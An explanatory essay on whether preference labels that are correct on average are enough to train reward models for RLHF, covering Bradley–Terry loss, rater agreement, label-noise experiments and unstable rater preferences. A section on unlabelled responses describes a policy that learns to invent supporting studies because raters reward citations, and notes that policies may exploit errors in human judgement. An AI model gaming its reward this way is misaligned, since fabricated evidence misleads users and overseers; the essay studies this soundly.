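# Whether preference labels that are right on average are enough to train a reward model

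## How preference labels become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers train it on preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. These people, called raters, are contractors, crowdworkers, or sometimes ordinary users. Once the reward model can predict the raters' choices, developers use its scores in place of the raters' judgments to train another model, the policy, whose responses users read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

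Developers train reward models on preference labels because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can choose between two answers. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to two groups who arrived at it independently in 2011. They also explain why developers put a reward model between the rater and the policy. Raters can label only a small share of what a policy produces, and a reward model can score the rest. Developers can also test a reward model by itself before any policy depends on it. The drawback is that a rater's judgement reaches the policy only through the reward model's scores.

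### From one comparison to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, which serves as the example here. About 40 contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, such as a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives one preference label, so four responses yield six labels and nine yield 36.

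At this point, the contractor's work is only a list of winning and losing responses. The list leaves out the reason for each choice, the time spent on it and which claims the contractor looked up, because the training formula doesn't use them.

That formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that every response has a reward r, and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

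P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model itself starts as a language model. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a next word, and trained the model to output one number instead. Training adjusts the model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. For a single label the loss is

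loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

and training lowers the average of this quantity over all labels. A large reward difference in the wrong direction costs the most.

Suppose that 100 raters compare the same two responses and 75 pick A. If the model predicts that a rater will pick A with probability P, the average loss is −0.75 log P − 0.25 log(1 − P), which is lowest at P = 0.75. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in scores gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The average loss is 0.56 at that difference, compared with 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.80 when they differ by 3. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 1.10 and 0 fit exactly as well as 6.10 and 5. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the contractors' own written answers had an average score of zero.

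Different situations can produce the same figure of 1.10. All 100 raters might lean slightly towards A, each choosing it three times in four, or 75 might firmly want A and 25 firmly want B. B might also be the better response, with most raters having missed the reason. The labels are identical in each situation, and so is the reward. Developers who take a majority vote before training also lose the proportion, since a 75–25 split and a 99–1 split both become a win for A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares training with and without a majority vote on public datasets that have several labels per pair.

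The second half of the pipeline needs no raters. The policy begins as a model that has already learned from written examples. It produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a brake, this could carry the policy towards text unlike anything the raters ever compared, where the scores may mean little. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, therefore subtracted a penalty for drift:

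R = r − (1/η) × log(π/π₀)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and η is the optimisation strength. If the policy has made a response ten times as likely as before, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.30. At η = 10 the penalty is 0.23, so a reward gain of 1.10 exceeds it. At η = 1 the penalty is 2.30, which is larger than the gain. The penalty also makes the policy less likely to collapse onto one stock answer.

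Developers can also skip this training and use best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and developers keep only the highest-scoring one. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing η. Both push the output further towards responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly by mistake.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in about 85% of comparisons, and contractors who had labelled none of the training data gave similar rankings. That is a large gain from labels of fairly ordinary quality. But contractors' judgement was both the training signal and the main measure of improvement, so a mistake shared by most contractors would have been rewarded in training and then counted as an improvement in evaluation.

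### Agreement and accuracy

Four easily confused percentages describe the quality of such labels. Agreement between raters is how often two raters choose the same response. The accuracy of one rater is how often that rater's choice matches the reference judgement, which is the standard for a correct label. The accuracy of the majority is how often the response most raters chose matches that judgement. The accuracy of the reward model on held-out labels is how often it gives the higher score to the response a rater chose, in pairs it was not trained on.

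The 75–25 case shows how much these can differ, assuming that raters choose independently and that the reward model has fitted the 1.10 difference perfectly.

| Quantity | If A is the better response | If B is the better response |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy of one rater | 75% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the majority of a large panel | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the reward model on held-out labels | 75% | 75% |

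Two raters agree when both choose A (0.75 × 0.75) or both choose B (0.25 × 0.25), so they agree 62.5% of the time. A developer can compute only the first and last rows from the labels alone, and those two rows are not enough to work out which column applies.

Agreement between raters can be used to estimate their accuracy, given a strong assumption. If every rater has the same accuracy p on every pair, and the raters err independently, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which would put p at about 84% (or 16%, since the equation has two solutions). This estimate is unreliable if the raters' errors aren't independent. For example, raters who always pick the longer response agree perfectly, no matter how often the longer response is worse.

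High agreement can also arise by chance when most responses get the same label. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged whether legal answers stayed within the documents supplied. Pairs of judges agreed on 84.3% of cases, but 86% of the responses were labelled "fully supported", and judges assigning that label at random at the same rate would agree about three times in four. Statistics such as Fleiss' κ and Krippendorff's α correct for chance agreement, whereas a raw percentage means little without knowing the number of options and how often each is chosen.

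### Published rates

Figures from before 2025 are historical, since they describe people comparing the outputs of much weaker models. The cleanest error rate among them comes from video games, where labels can be checked against the score. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had contractors compare clips of under two seconds and observed mistakes in 5 to 10% of labels. They distinguished these mistakes from cases in which the rater wanted something other than a high score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the rater penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. Error rates were higher on other tasks. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, cite a range of 12 to 37% from a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues.

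In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues compared raters' labels with researchers' labels. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, but the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the reference labels were themselves inconsistent. On another set, taking the most common label of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

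For InstructGPT, the contractors who produced the training labels agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training set with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. Much of the shortfall from 100% may come from disagreement among raters, which no single score per response can predict, so the 69.6% figure does not mean that the reward model errs three times in ten.

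A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which labels it is tested against. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 relabel HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested existing reward models on a cleaned version. Accuracy on the mixed test set ranged from 46% to 80%, where random guessing would score 50%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, so they don't show how well the reward models or GPT-4 would agree with a careful person.

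Newer figures on agreement are not much better. Human raters in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's α of 0.701 among a small group of PhD students who worked from written criteria, and its quality control removed 15% of the samples because the students could not reach consensus. Such filtering makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it also removes the cases people find hardest to judge. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, two agreed on 52.54%, and each chose differently on 8.29%. On average, two raters therefore agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for uniform guessing.

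Raters do not fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. This rate was 73.9% when their first verdict had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". Under the independence formula above, 68% self-agreement corresponds to a rater who picks the response that matches their settled preference 80% of the time. The sample is too small to give the exact value much weight, but the result suggests that some disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency.

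*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives the largest recent figure for noisy labels, 38.97% of HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600), but this figure also needs the most careful interpretation. It counts labels flagged by Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that are improbable given a model's predictions. A flagged label may be a mistake, but it may equally be an honest minority opinion or a correct choice that the model failed to predict. Nobody checked the flagged labels against a reference judgement.

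### What makes a label right

Measuring the accuracy of labels, unlike measuring their agreement, requires a reference judgement from outside the labels. The choice of reference is partly philosophical. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that a rater can play, each of which supplies a different reference judgement.

Under the extension model, the rater stands in for the system's designers, who would judge every case themselves if they had the time. For example, no fact settles whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, so the right label is the one the designers would have given, and they may overrule a rater who chose differently. InstructGPT mostly fits this description. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room, and set a soft cut-off for applicants at 75% agreement with the researchers.

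Under the evidence model, a rater's label is evidence about what is true. If two responses give different doses of a medicine, the right label favours the response with the correct dose, whatever the designer or the majority believes, and a pharmacist's label is stronger evidence than a passer-by's. Labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks. If 30% of a community finds some song lyrics offensive, a rater who finds them offensive has not made a mistake. The aim in this case is to estimate that proportion, which a majority vote would discard.

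Under the authority model, a label counts because of who gives it. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He grants that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the public has a claim to be heard on how the system should handle the question. The right label is then whatever a representative panel decides.

These differences affect how to check labels. Rater agreement is a sensible test under the extension model and for factual evidence. Where raters represent a divided public, disagreement is part of what the developer set out to record, so dropping the outliers damages the data. Labels can be inaccurate even under the authority model, because a person with every right to decide can still misread a response or miss a passage in it. The natural reference judgement in such cases is what the same rater would choose if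 fully informed.

A single label often mixes the roles. InstructGPT's contractors had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but their instructions didn't specify whose idea of harmless to use. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains low agreement rates in the field. He proposes splitting the rating into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and checks. He concedes that this takes more computation, and he doesn't settle how to weigh the dimensions.

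Developers no longer rely only on human labels. Coyne still calls RLHF the dominant method in 2026, but he describes AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses, as a major new trend. It is much cheaper, and early studies found it about as good or better on benchmarks. Where a program can verify the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers can use the result of the check as the reward. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preference rewards and these verifier-based objectives side by side. People remain useful where no program can check the answer, and as guides for AI raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that language models labelling under human guidance reached higher agreement than either people or language models working alone. People also supply test data, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses the more consistent human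 labels to evaluate models. A human label that guides an AI rater can influence many comparisons that no person sees, so its quality matters even where people do little of the labelling.

One side of the dispute holds that labels only need to match the reference judgement often enough to train a reward model, because scattered mistakes cancel out across many labels. The other side holds that hurried and partly informed raters make the same mistakes on the same kinds of comparisons, so how they choose labels determines what the reward model learns, no matter how accurate the labels are on average.

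## The case that labels right on average are enough

The idea that scattered mistakes cancel out is much older than machine learning. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries that also applies to raters. It assumes that one of two responses is better and that an odd number of raters vote on which. Every rater has the same chance, above 50%, of picking the better response, and the votes are independent, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the majority is right more often than a single rater, and its accuracy rises toward 100% with each pair of raters added.

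Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove this by working out what two extra raters can change. Their votes matter only if the panel split by a single vote. A majority that was right by one vote turns wrong if both newcomers err, and a majority that was wrong by one vote turns right if both newcomers choose correctly. When p is above 50%, corrections are more common than new mistakes. For a panel of 2m + 1 raters, adding two raises the majority's accuracy by

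C(2m + 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

where C(2m + 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m raters from the panel. Only the last factor can be negative, which happens when p is below 50%.

If each rater is right 70% of the time and the raters err independently, the majority vote of three raters is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five raters and 98.3% with 25.

| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
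|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| 55% | 59.3% | 69.4% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |

Real panels do less well than this. For the three-rater panels in OpenAI's summarisation project, Condorcet's formula predicts a rise from 72% to 81%, but agreement with the researchers reached only 77%. The raters may have shared some mistakes, some pairs may have been much harder than others, or the researchers' own labels may have been unreliable.

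### One label per pair

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that public preference datasets usually include each pair only once, with one label. They calculate that if between 30% and 70% of raters would choose A, estimating that share directly to within ten percentage points takes 81 to 97 labels per pair for 95% confidence, or 28 to 34 for 75% confidence. At 81 labels per pair, a dataset of 160,000 pairs would need about 13 million labels.

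A reward model needs far fewer comparisons per response because it doesn't estimate each response's score separately. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Chatbot Arena used 1.7 million comparisons to give each of 130 chatbots a Bradley–Terry score, whereas a typical preference dataset has only one comparison for every two responses. The reward model computes every score from features of the text, with the same weights for all responses, so a label on one pair shifts the scores of every response with similar features.

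Suppose a dataset has 10,000 different pairs, and in each pair one response answers the question and the other evades it. Raters label each pair once and choose the answer 70% of the time. If the reward model has a single weight w for answering the question, the loss is lowest at w = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Because all 10,000 labels are used to estimate this one weight, its standard error is only about 0.02. The trained model then scores the answer higher in every pair, including the 3,000 or so where the rater chose the evasion. If answering is always better, the model is 100% accurate on these pairs even though its training labels were only 70% accurate.

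Real reward models have far more weights and also learn their features. Sun and colleagues prove that pooling still works in principle. If the true reward varies smoothly with the features and raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the estimated reward differences converge to the true ones as labels accumulate.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) adds a rate of convergence. It bounds the regret, the true reward lost by always picking the response with the highest estimated score. Up to a constant, regret is at most the squared error of the scores raised to the power 1/(3 − 2c), where c runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the data contain fewer close calls. With a squared error of 0.001, and ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.1 at c = 0 and approaches 0.001 as c approaches 1. Clear preferences help because a scoring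 error reduces the true reward only if it changes which response scores highest, and that takes a larger error when the preference is clear.

These guarantees are weak for realistic numbers of labels and input dimensions. The bound's main term shrinks as N^(−s/(d + 2s)), where N is the number of labels, d is the number of input dimensions and s measures how smooth the reward is. With s = 2 and d = 1,000, going from one label to 300,000 shrinks that term by only 2.5%. Reward models clearly learn much faster, so the better evidence for pooling comes from experiments.

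### Why the raters' reasons drop out

Averaging works only if raters are mostly right, but another argument for this view doesn't assume that they are. As the 75–25 example showed, the average loss on a pair for a given reward model depends only on the share of raters who choose each response, whatever their reasons. If two label processes give the same probability p of choosing A over B on every pair, every reward model has the same expected loss under both, so the same model is best under both.

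For example, one team of raters might read responses A and B in full while another reads only the opening lines. If 70% of each team choose A, and the teams' choice frequencies also match on every other pair, their labels will train the same reward model, apart from sampling noise. Anyone who objects to hurried raters therefore has to show that hurrying changes the choice frequencies on at least some pairs.

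The argument is valid, but it requires p to match on every pair, and equal average accuracy does not guarantee that. Suppose one team is right 80% of the time on every pair, while another is always right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the other 20%, all of which concern doses of medicine. Both teams are 80% accurate on average, but a reward model that fits the first team's probabilities ranks every pair correctly, and one that fits the second team's ranks the doses backwards. The full set of label probabilities is enough to determine the reward model, but average accuracy is not, because many different sets of probabilities have the same average.

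Even a perfect match between two patterns would not show that the resulting reward model is good. For example, the careful team might prefer short answers, while the hurried team wants complete answers but never reads far enough to notice what the short ones leave out. The two teams could then produce identical labels and so the same reward model, but only the careful team would get the answers it wants.

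For some purposes, a reward model doesn't need to match probabilities, and a weaker condition is enough. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model can get the size of every difference wrong and still pick the right response. Sun and colleagues assume that raters are at least 50% accurate on every pair and become more accurate as the gap in true reward grows. They prove that if a model agrees closely enough with such raters' labels, it also orders most pairs correctly. The team that reverses every dose averages 80% accuracy but doesn't meet the assumption about raters. The proof also requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the labels, but InstructGPT's reward models predicted only 72.4% of their own raters' choices.

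### Experiments with random labels

Researchers have also tested how much label noise reward models tolerate by deliberately corrupting the labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, used four public datasets: HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, PKU-SafeRLHF, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a randomly chosen share of the pairs, then trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held up until they had swapped 30 to 40% of the labels.

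They found the same pattern on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Accuracy on ordinary chat and safety questions changed little until 40% of labels were wrong. On harder chat questions and on reasoning, most of the models were too weak to show whether wrong labels mattered.

Shen and colleagues explain this through the models' confidence. As they swapped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, which made the models less certain but did not generally reverse their rankings. Simple algebra gives the same result. If random swaps affect a share f of the labels, a choice probability p becomes

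p′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5)

If 30% of labels are swapped at random, a 90% probability that one response is preferred becomes 66%, and the reward difference between the two responses shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66. The difference keeps its sign as long as the fraction swapped, f, is below 50%. The reward model's accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay the same if there are enough labels. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2f)², so it is about 6 times as large when 30% of labels are swapped and 25 times as large at 40%.

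Many datasets can offset much of this effect because they contain more labels than training requires. In the same experiments, reward models trained on only 10 to 25% of some datasets, including HH-RLHF, reached over 95% of the accuracy they reached with the full dataset.

Even so, "unaffected" is too strong a word for the results. With 30% of the labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out labels. Random guessing scores 50%, so a model that keeps nine-tenths of its accuracy, falling from 70% to 63%, loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. The worst result, 79%, came from Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF. An equal proportional drop would take a model from 70% to about 55%.

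Swapping 30% of the labels did improve one measure on UltraFeedback, narrowing the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. This is a limited benefit, since a model that always predicted 50% would have no gap.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the HelpSteer2 dataset. HelpSteer2's raters grade how much better one response is than the other on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The researchers replaced some of these labels with random points on the scale. Three of the seven points favour the wrong response, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of them. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar benchmark.

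| Labels replaced at random | Labels reversed (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Afsharrad and colleagues say performance at 25% noise matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench the error rate rose by a quarter, from 15.7% to 19.6%. Still, with half the labels replaced by noise, the reward model kept three-quarters of its advantage over guessing on RewardBench.

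Accuracy fell more on difficult comparisons. With half the labels random, it fell from 0.941 to 0.894 on ordinary chat and from 0.728 to 0.636 on hard chat. The scores for single categories are unstable, however. Accuracy on reasoning was higher with every label random (0.668) than with half of them random (0.619), even though fully random labels contain nothing to learn from.

In a separate test, the same researchers moved labels one step up or down the scale, with the direction chosen at random. Average RewardBench accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they moved every label. This is good evidence that reward models tolerate imprecise grading, since a single step can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The researchers call this systematic noise, but the test doesn't show how reward models handle systematic errors, meaning mistakes that recur in one direction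 on a recognisable kind of prompt or response.

### When inconsistency is informative

Some inconsistency in the labels can even help a reward model learn how much better one response is than another. If every rater always chose the better response, the labels would show only how the responses rank. A slight improvement and an enormous one would both win 100% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry loss would keep falling as the reward difference grew, so no finite difference would fit best.

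Suppose instead that 60% of raters choose A over B and 95% choose B over C. The reward differences are then ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, so B's lead over C is about seven times A's lead over B. The sizes of these gaps matter when a policy can either always produce B or produce A and C with equal probability. If B has a reward of zero, the second option averages −1.27, so B is the better choice, which the order alone would not show.

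In a related result, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that when the right decision is always obvious, no number of observed decisions can reveal how the decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against another. One of their examples is whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfect test shows that the traveller is healthy, nobody would impose a quarantine, so the decision reveals nothing about how an official weighs public health against freedom of movement. If the official knows only the probability of disease, the level of risk at which they impose a quarantine reveals that trade-off. An official who quarantines travellers at a 20% risk but not at 10% treats missing a sick traveller as between four and nine times as bad as detaining a healthy one.

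This supports the case for noisy labels only by analogy. The official is unsure of the facts but makes the best decision given the odds, whereas a rater who picks the worse response has made a mistake. A reward model can learn the strength of a preference from mistakes only if they become rarer as the gap between the responses widens, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Random swaps are equally likely whatever the gap. If 30% of labels are swapped, the shares of 60% and 95% become 54% and 68%. The order stays the same, but the ratio between the two reward differences falls from 7.3 to 4.7.

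How much disagreement is useful depends on what the developer needs. The analysis by Sun and colleagues implies that close comparisons are better for measuring the size of a reward difference, because the size is hard to estimate from near-unanimous choices. The results from Luo and colleagues suggest that clear preferences are better when the aim is to pick the best response. Lin and colleagues kept only pairs with large score differences and obtained better policies from fewer labels, as judged by GPT-4, which suggests that including the closest pairs can make a policy worse.

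### The assumptions behind each argument

Averaging labels depends on raters making independent errors and doing better than chance. With one label per pair, both conditions must hold across the whole group of pairs that the reward model treats as similar. If most raters make the same mistake on such a group, pooling their labels reinforces it.

Labels on close pairs may not be better than chance. Lin and colleagues sorted 512 pairs from HH-RLHF by the difference between the two responses' reward scores and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, but less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest. This doesn't prove that the labels were worse than chance, because GPT-4 may have been wrong.

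The argument that only label probabilities matter applies regardless of accuracy, but it assumes that both groups of raters label the same pairs, with the same probabilities on each pair, and that developers train on the labels alone. A developer who also records raters' identities or response times could distinguish between two labeling processes that produce identical choices.

In the noise experiments, both teams chose which labels to corrupt without regard to what the responses contained, so their results carry over to human raters only if human mistakes are just as unrelated to content. Both teams also treated the original labels as correct. Shen and colleagues drew their held-out labels from the same datasets as their training labels, so a reward model that learned a mistake common to both would be scored as correct. RewardBench provides a more independent check, although it measures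 how well a reward model ranks responses, not how good a policy trained on its scores would be.

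## The case that the way raters reach their labels matters

The argument that only label probabilities matter applies to pairs that raters have labelled. A policy in training writes responses that no rater has compared, and the reward model scores them by extending whatever pattern fitted the existing labels. Raters would judge these new responses by what they look for when they choose, and the labels don't record that.

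### Responses that nobody has labelled

Suppose two teams compare answers to health questions, and some answers cite a study. One team reads the study and favours the answer if the study supports it. The other team favours answers that have a citation, without reading the study. The starting model cites only real studies that support its claims, so both teams choose the answer with a citation equally often, say 70% of the time, and their labels train the same reward model. Later in training, the policy starts to invent studies. The first team would now reject answers that cite them, while the second would still choose those answers 70% of the time.

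Suppose the reward model has one weight for real support and another for the presence of a citation. The two features always occur together in the labelled pairs, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. It is lowest when they add up to 0.85, however that total is divided between them. A training method that favours small weights would split the total evenly. The reward model would then predict that raters choose an answer with an invented study over one with no study 60% of the time, which is wrong for both teams.

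Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general problem as one of spurious correlations, in which behaviour earns reward because it usually accompanies the goal, although it has no value in itself. They see an advantage of human feedback in letting developers refine the reward as the policy changes. In the example, new labels would correct the reward model if they came from the team that reads the studies, but would reinforce its mistake if they came from the other team. Kaufmann and colleagues also mention the concern that a policy may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

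This does not refute the mathematical result. Once both teams have labelled the invented studies, the difference between them appears in their choice frequencies, and a defender of the result can say that only the frequencies ever mattered. But developers choose their raters, instructions and working conditions before those frequencies exist. They therefore have to predict how people will judge unfamiliar responses, which requires knowing what the raters check. This knowledge matters less if the policy stays close to its starting behaviour.

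Labels from one kind of prompt can also fail to predict preferences on another. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models and scored 68,371 responses. The model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not in those where people could ask about anything, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who had sampled only one kind of conversation would have misjudged both models on the other. This shows that the choice of pairs to label matters, but not that knowing the raters' reasons would have made up for the missing pairs.

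### Answers without a preference behind them

A different objection applies even to pairs that raters have labelled. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that before deciding how to pool labels, developers should ask whether the labels express preferences at all. RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference and that the rating task captures it. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research and psychology to describe three ways these assumptions fail.

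A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same questions at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to have no stable view. Later research suggested that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know".

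A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations are prominent at that moment. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this idea in a 1995 article. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people would choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. A single fixed ranking can't produce both answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a similar test for AI responses. The test converts a rater's scores for two responses into a choice and checks whether it matches a direct comparison.

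Raters may not have firm preferences behind their pairwise choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people compared AI responses and picked the better one. In 200 trials, the researchers then presented the rejected response as the one the person had chosen. Participants detected 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. Some who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so missing a swap doesn't prove that a person had no preference. They may have forgotten which of the two unfamiliar texts they had chosen.

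Raters can also have firm preferences but read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each rater will give the same answer again. This may have happened in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs later in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point. But agreement between raters (Krippendorff's α) was 0.606 for similarity of form and only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. The raters may have understood "meaning" differently, although lasting differences of opinion would produce the same pattern. Developers need to know which explanation is right, because they might train separate reward models for people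 with different values, but should rewrite the instructions if people have read them differently.

### Why pooling cannot supply the missing preference

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one of the two responses is better. But raters may have to choose between two greetings when none of them has a view on which is better. If they guess, the share choosing A approaches 50%, and the reward model learns a difference of about zero, which does little harm. If 65% pick the longer greeting because length is the easiest difference to see, the reward difference approaches 0.62 in favor of the longer one. Hiring more raters only gives a more precise estimate of how strongly length affects people who have no preference.

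Developers can remove some of these influences without knowing which raters have a real preference. If raters tend to pick whichever response is on the left, showing each response half the time on the left and half on the right cancels the effect. This doesn't work for length or wording, which stay the same wherever the response appears.

Ghafouri and colleagues are less strict about constructed preferences. They accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object when the choice depends on features that a reward model should not learn, such as surface wording or presentation order.

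The objection is also stronger for labels meant to represent the rater's own values than for labels on factual questions. A rater with no opinion on a factual question, such as the dose of a medicine, merely lacks information. On a question of values, the rater might not form a view even with more information, so there may be no fully informed judgement to compare the label with.

### Similar prompts, different scores

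Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these failures in two datasets in which the same person had scored similar items more than once. The first was PRISM, whose participants wrote their own prompts and scored the responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The second was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100, without seeing any AI responses.

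To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher for texts with closer meanings. They set the threshold at 0.9 for PRISM, where some prompts recur word for word, and at 0.7 for PluriHarms, where none do. They called a rater inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if their two scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within raters.

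| Dataset | Similar pairs | At least 15 points apart | Mean gap | Median rater's rate of inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 23.7 points | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 16.3 points | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If 547 of the 683 pairs differed by 14 points or less, the other 136 would have to differ by more than 60 points on average to produce a mean of 23.7. A robustness check in the same paper lists 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold and finds 55% of them inconsistent, much closer to the median rater's 56.4%. But that larger pool may include different models' answers to the same prompt, since each opening prompt in PRISM got up to four answers. Raters ought to score those answers differently, so neither 20% nor 55% is a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

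### The 44 repeated cases

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to exact repeats. Of these, 135 had identical prompts, 65 of those also had identical responses, and in 44 of those the same model had written both responses. In each of these 44 cases, the same person had given the same response two scores that differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average.

They coded each case for the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria for judging it conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They used these codes to judge which explanation fitted best.

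| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

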